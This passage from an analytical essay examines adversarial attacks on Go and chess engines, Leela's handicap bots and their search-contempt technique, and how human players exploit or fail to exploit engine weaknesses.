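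Amateur players looked at 100 examples from the study and agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them. They could confirm that the target's new move was a mistake in every case when the target was a network playing without search, and in 70 per cent of cases when it used search.

The altered positions are legal, but an opponent can't easily produce them. In the two-stone version, KataGo has to play a pointless stone of its own. In the one-stone version, one side in effect passes. Lan and colleagues acknowledge they had no systematic way to guide the engine into such a position during play.

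The closest chess equivalent also involves a network without search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move, leaving out positions in which a player had gained extra pieces by promotion. The network chose Stockfish's top move 56 per cent of the time in ordinary test positions, 30 per cent in positions with extra pieces, and 2 per cent in artificial positions with up to 15 white knights. The drop is partly because a player with extra pieces often has many good moves to choose from. But the network also did worse than Stockfish's search in games from shuffled starting positions. Search lets an engine correct some of its network's mistakes, so some attacks that work on a network alone would fail against the whole engine.

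### An attack from the starting position

No published work appears to describe a program trained to beat a full-strength chess engine from the starting position. This is weak evidence about whether it can be done, because somebody may have tried and failed without publishing, or few people may have tried. Training such a program takes a lot of computation, since the opposing engine has to search thousands or millions of positions per move over a very large number of games.

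Draws also make such an attacker difficult to train. A program learns from the difference between games it wins and games it loses, but against a full-strength chess engine, a weak attacker would lose nearly every game and an equally strong one would draw most of them. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem in Go, so they trained their attacker first on weaker versions of KataGo and then on stronger ones. It soon did well against an early version that played without search, but improved only gradually against later versions.

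The same approach could work in chess. An experimenter could first run an attacker against Leela at one node per move, where Fluri and colleagues found many large contradictions, and then raise the node count step by step. If the attacker still won at a million nodes while losing to ordinary engines of Leela's strength, Leela would have a serious fault that an opponent could exploit. If the attacker's wins turned into draws as the search grew, the result would favour the strength view.

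The attacker would also have to face slightly altered copies of the engine, so it could not win by repeating one memorised line. Someone trying to learn about closed positions would want an attacker that wins many different games by the same method.

### Days of computing for each move

Correspondence chess comes closest to matching a patient, machine-assisted opponent against strong engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines and gives them days to think about a move. Five days of computing is 2,400 times the usual three minutes, or about 11 doublings. At the rate Stockfish 17's search deepens from the starting position, that would add about 15 ply of nominal depth. The player can also make the engine examine moves it ranks low, which helped Leela in Steingrimsson's fortress tests.

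Draws are by far the most common result in the federation's strongest events, which suggests that current engines don't have faults a patient opponent could easily use to win. Players have good reason to look for such faults, since one win can decide first place when nearly every game is drawn, and they have enough time to do it.

But the defender also has an engine and days to think. A plan that would beat an engine at three minutes per move may fail because the defender runs the engine overnight, or sees the danger and overrules the engine's move. So the draws are better evidence that chess has a wide drawing margin than that an unaided engine has no serious faults. They also don't show whether players ever aim for positions that engines misjudge, as Levy did, or just play the best moves they can find.

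The few decisive games could provide a better test. An experimenter would have an engine analyze each position where the loser could still draw, first for three minutes and then for several days. If the engine chose the losing move only in the shorter search, more search was enough to fix the error. If it chose the losing move both times, the winner would have exploited a lasting fault in a real game from the starting position. The test would have to use the engine version that was current when the game was played, because newer versions may have trained on similar positions.

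### Why Go may be different

Automated attacks have succeeded against the strong Go engine KataGo, but none has succeeded against a strong chess engine. An early version of the KataGo attack drew objections, including from Lan and colleagues, because it won through a scoring rule that treats some doomed stones as alive. Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against a version of KataGo that they had protected from that trick, and the attacker found a weakness in how KataGo played. KataGo would let a large group of its stones close into a ring, treat the ring as safe, and detect the danger too late to save it.

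A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team also studied games from different stages of training, up to 545 million steps. In every win the expert examined, the attacker captured an important group that KataGo had misjudged, and KataGo never lost just by playing too cautiously. Early on, the attacker won by various short-range captures, without a consistent plan that a person could follow. These games suggested that early versions of KataGo without search had trouble counting liberties, the empty points next to a group that keep it from capture.

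Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences, mostly with new versions of the ring. The defences seem to have covered particular examples of the weakness without removing it, much as Zahavy and colleagues' network learned particular fortress walls without learning what makes a wall hold. This is a problem for the design view, because adding the right training examples may not fix a fault.

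Several differences between the games might explain why chess has no comparable result.

| Difference | Why it could matter | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | A chess engine can make several errors and still draw. Under the usual rules, a Go game has a winner. | Nobody seems to have tested this directly. |
| Number of legal moves | Chess has about 35 in a typical position and Go about 150, so a Go search examines a smaller share of the possible lines. | More search reduces errors in both games, but the Go attack also beat KataGo at superhuman settings. |
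| Type of engine | Stockfish examines millions of positions with a small network. KataGo and Leela examine far fewer with a large one. | Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in both types of chess engine, but did not attack them over whole games. |
| Time spent looking for faults | People have tried to trick chess programs since the 1970s, while KataGo had been public for only a few years. | The ring weakness survived three deliberate repairs in Go. No similar test exists for chess. |

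Engine type probably can't explain the contrast alone, because Leela's design resembles KataGo's and nobody has published a full-game attack on full-strength Leela either. Draws are a more promising explanation.

An experiment could separate the effect of draws from the other differences between chess and Go. The attacker and the chess engine would start from openings close to Kaufman's line between a drawn and a won position, about 0.7 of a pawn, with the engine on the worse side. A small error would then often lose, as it does in Go. To check that the openings were not just too difficult to defend, an ordinary engine with the attacker's rating would also play the attacker's side against the same opponent. If the attacker won many more games than the ordinary engine, the drawing margin had been hiding faults in normal chess. If it won no more often, the contrast with Go would probably come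 from the search or the structure of chess positions.

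## Handicap games between people and engines since 2024

Handicap games remove the drawing margin that protects an engine in normal chess. An engine that starts without a knight would always lose to a perfect opponent, so its exploitability is zero whatever faults it has, because its mistakes can't make that result worse. These games therefore measure only practical exploitation. If the hidden-fault view is right, the old methods should work again in them.

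Several versions of Leela that start without a knight, a rook or a queen accept challenges on Lichess, and together they passed one million games on 6 December 2025. Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers, and many of the results below come from his reports. He has an interest in the bots doing well, but the games are public.

### Results and time limits

In the table, 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. The last column shows each score as a rating gap, calculated with the Elo formula.

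| Date | Human | Bot's handicap | Time limit | Score (human first) | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 | Human +145 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 | Bot +280 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ | Human +45 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ | Bot +490 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 | Bot +340 |
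| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ | Bot +130 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 | Bot +155 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 | Human +60 |

The Czech grandmaster David Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand (Sadler 2024, *GM David Navara*). He won both games at 5+3, then shortened the time limit twice to give the bot a better chance, and still scored 2½–1½ at each faster limit.

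The bot became much stronger later that year. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a new network had 14 wins, two draws and two losses against Lenderman, an American grandmaster. Komodo Dragon, the best previous engine at knight odds, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters.

Benjamin won his first two games and none of the other six. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), the bot's operators raised its search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes per move after the third game. The bot then outscored him, though Kaufman admitted that this could be a coincidence. The same thread reports that Caruana lost heavily at blitz when he was number two in the world. In the TalkChess thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman writes that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games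 before Nakamura's match. Nakamura's 2–14 loss, also reported in The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), was good by comparison.

Kaufman (2025) gives the rook-odds score in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and says Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more. Nakamura did about 210 rating points better than at knight odds. The project's rule of thumb counts each extra pawn's worth of material as 70 points and having White as about 100. It predicts a gain of roughly 170, because he had White in eight of the 14 games.

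The time limit affected results even more than the choice of piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares two sets of rook-odds games. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2, the bot performed like a player rated 2909. Against the Jerusalem field, which had an average rating of 2166 and played at 90+30, it performed at 2321. The bot moved at blitz speed in both sets, so the gap of about 600 points mainly reflects how much worse people play when they have to hurry. The true gap is probably smaller, because 12 of the 17 Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23 and many were likely stronger than their ratings.

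Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about level with the knight-odds bot at 10+5, but another participant in the *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* thread doubted that the extra time over 3+2 could be worth 338 points. Kaufman's later figures support the doubt. In a 60-move game, a player has five minutes at 3+2, 15 minutes at 10+5 and two hours at 90+30. If the 600 points between 3+2 and 90+30 are spread evenly over each doubling of time, going from 3+2 to 10+5 gains only about 210.

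Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz games prove very little, because people make blind errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He said people lost partly through tactical blunders and partly because the bot gradually outplayed them, in varying proportions. The Jerusalem games and Benjamin's match are therefore better evidence of how well an engine judges positions than the blitz scores are. The project estimates from the Jerusalem results that an evenly matched opponent at classical time limits would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

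*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a public challenge that Xiong won. Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to make a plus score in 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen in return for one knight. Players at master level and above played more than 400 games at 3+1, and only Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead. On 21 March 2026 the project opened a similar challenge in which the bot starts without its two knights, but no result seems to have been announced.

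### How the bots work

Ordinary engines play handicap chess badly because their search assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, explains this with a position from a game by Kaissa, a Soviet program of the 1970s. Kaissa was in check from a queen and could move its king or block with a rook, which White would take. The king move allowed a forced mate, so Kaissa gave up the rook. But the mate began with a sacrifice that even a grandmaster could overlook, while the free rook was obvious. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, reported in the same discussion that Komodo Dragon still makes the same choice.

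The early Leela bots dealt with this problem through contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives the setting as 450, which makes the search score positions roughly as if Leela were rated 450 points above its opponent. This worked at knight odds but less well as more pieces were removed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), when the bishops were missing the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and failed to account for the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused. The network had learned from normal games, where a side rarely has no bishops so early.

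According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developers then trained special networks by taking a strong Leela network and continuing its training on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. In those games, a version of Leela played a piece down against a network that imitates human players. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned to play a piece down with White and to predict human moves, including mistakes, with Black.

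Search-contempt, which the developers added in late February 2025, changes the search itself. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), Leela's usual tree search stays the same on the bot's turns in the tree. On the opponent's turns, the search works normally until the position has received a fixed number of visits, and then it freezes each reply's share of those visits. From then on it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however bad they turn out to be.

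Suppose the limit is ten visits and a natural-looking reply has received six of them. Deeper search shows that this reply loses, while the other replies refute the bot's move. A normal search would shift its visits to the refutations, and the bot's expected score would fall towards zero. With frozen proportions, the search still chooses the natural reply 60 per cent of the time, so the bot's move keeps an expected score of about 0.6 and the bot will probably play it. The move is objectively bad, but a hurried person may fall into the trap.

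### Why more search can make the bot worse

Without search-contempt, a bot plays handicap chess better as it searches more nodes, but only up to a point. The developers therefore limited it to about 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond those limits it plays more like a normal engine, which stops setting traps because it finds the refutation of each one. Joshi measured this effect at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

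| Nodes per move | Win percentage, normal search | Win percentage, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43 | 36.76 |
| 800 | 35.25 | 57.81 |
| 20,000 | 25.40 | 81.73 |

At 800 nodes, where the normal search does best, the bot won 57.81 per cent with search-contempt and 35.25 per cent without it. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent, give the number of games or explain how the percentages treat draws. If they are average scores, the difference is worth about 160 rating points, close to the 150 that Joshi says the bots gained against people online. The project tests mostly against networks that imitate people, so the opponent was probably one of those. The gap of almost 450 points at 20,000 nodes may partly reflect how well the method exploits that network's imitation of people.

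Search-contempt may only postpone the problem. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, writes in Kaufman's thread that the search "eventually refutes itself and stops trying for tricks". He suggests using an idea from the attack on KataGo, in which a human-like network would run its own small search at each of the opponent's turns. The odds bots already resemble the KataGo attacker, except that they target a person.

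An engine's win percentage declines with longer searches even though its judgement improves, because accurate judgement is less useful in a lost position, where every move loses against perfect play. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the strategy to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but one who always plays paper against a habitual rock player wins more and becomes vulnerable to scissors.

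Joshi also found that search-contempt exposes errors in Leela's own network. In one game Leela played against itself from a normal start, with the limit set to five visits, the search chose a pawn move to d6. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the network alone scored the resulting position at 0.004, or level, but its true value was about −0.82. A normal search found the error and avoided the move. Leela's network can therefore be badly wrong about a position that arises in play, but a modest search corrected it here, as the strength view predicts.

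### Closed positions now favour the engine

Players once locked the pawns to beat computers, but now the engine often locks them first. Kaufman says that in the queen-for-knight games, Leela often played for a closed position where it was hard for the opponent to win without giving back material. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames when they were ahead by only about a piece.

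A blocked position helps an engine that starts without a rook, as it helped Nakamura against Rybka in 2008, because a missing rook matters little where it would have had no open lines. A blocked position also tends towards a draw, which is a gain for a side that started with a lost game. To win, the person with the extra material has to open the position, often with little time left, and the engine calculates better once it is open.

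Sadler shows how the bot uses its pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. In one blitz game, Leela started without a knight against a player rated 2354 on Lichess and advanced its pawns to d5, f4 and g5. It also exchanged pieces when this removed an active enemy piece, although the side that is behind usually avoids exchanges. Black's remaining bishop and knight had few useful moves, and on move 28 a quiet king move trapped a black rook on e3. Leela won nine moves later.

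Navara's match shows that a strong player can still win closed positions against a bot. In the fifth game Leela played a Benoni structure with a locked centre, and Navara exchanged pieces, brought a knight round by a long route and won a pawn on the queenside. In the tenth he blocked each of Leela's pawn breaks and advanced slowly without allowing counterplay. But he was playing the early bot, which had neither the special network nor search-contempt.

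Nobody seems to have measured the reversal. Kaufman's account of closed positions is an impression from a few hundred games, and Sadler chose games he found impressive. Lichess keeps the games, so a researcher could sort them by how many pawns were locked by move 20 and compare the human scores with what the players' ratings predict. This would test the three views directly if the positions compared had the same material and similar time left on the clock.

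### What people still exploit

The bots allow repetition surprisingly often. They are configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap, so they treat a draw as a good result when an opening goes badly for them. Participants in the 2026 challenge found that they could draw fairly easily while still far ahead, but the prize required a plus score, so draws didn't help much.

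The Leela Chess Zero project says the bot performed better against stronger opponents in Jerusalem because weaker players accept the repetition and stronger ones play on. Its performance rating was 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall. The scores don't support that explanation, because titled players drew five of their 17 games and the others drew three of 14. But there were too few games to disprove it.

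Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Colombian amateur who plays on Lichess as Catecan, provides the clearest case of old-fashioned anti-computer play. In the days after Nakamura lost his rook-odds match, Restrepo drew three games in a row with the same bot at the same time limit. He played White and had a blitz rating of 2082. In the longest game he followed David Levy's "do nothing" strategy almost exactly, letting the pawns lock on both wings and then spending most of a hundred moves shifting his king between g1 and h1 while the bot rearranged its pieces. The game ended in a draw on move 125.

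Restrepo's results over many games are more informative than those three draws. The project's queen-odds leaderboard estimates each person's strength against the bot, correcting for colour and time limit. In a copy he posted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* in May 2025, he ranks 11th out of 100, with a rating of 2626 after 3,421 games, more than 500 points above his blitz rating. He played mostly one-minute games, where the correction for time is large, so the true gap may be smaller, but it still suggests that his method wins him more points than his general strength would.

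His method produces draws and almost no wins. He reported in Kaufman's discussion of the Liang match that he drew nine games and lost one at queen-for-knight odds. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (2025) he celebrated only his second win at queen odds, after thousands of games. The bot would have lost all of these games against a perfect opponent, so the draws were bad results for it only compared with its usual score against players of his rating. Locking the pawns lets a weaker player avoid losing, but it also gives up a winning advantage.

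Simplifying into an endgame is different, because it would work against any opponent who is a piece down. Navara's five principles were to keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock, which a coach would also tell a player with an extra piece against a human. Kaufman says that it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four, whoever the opponent is. The five people who won at rook odds in Jerusalem all simplified into winning endgames. They all scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which compares each move with Stockfish's choice, whereas some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The wins came from precise play, and there is no sign that they depended on a particular weakness in the bot.

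A player could exploit the bot's reluctance to trade pieces. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this makes its position worse. An opponent who knows this habit could offer trades to gain time. Nobody seems to have tested how many points this would gain.

Repeated attempts at one opening can also work. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, the Lichess player ArnieChipmunk describes using trial and error to find weaknesses in the bot's openings. At knight odds the bot often follows normal opening theory. This suits it in closed openings but is risky in sharp ones, where the missing knight can ruin a line that theory considers good for White. The player chose the Philidor Countergambit, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5, which has a terrible reputation for Black when White has all the pieces. Leela played into a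 line in which Black sacrifices a rook on move 6, an idea worked out by Paul Morphy, the leading player of the 1850s.

The player needed several attempts to reach the line and win from it. The bot varies its first move and seldom plays 1.e4 when it starts without its queenside knight, so he had to wait for the right opening. Even with a winning advantage, he needed dozens of moves to win a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns. The line exploits the bot's opening choices, but the extra knight also helped, and one published win is little evidence of how often the line would work. Kaufman also updates the bots' opening book, so he can remove a losing line once he notices it.
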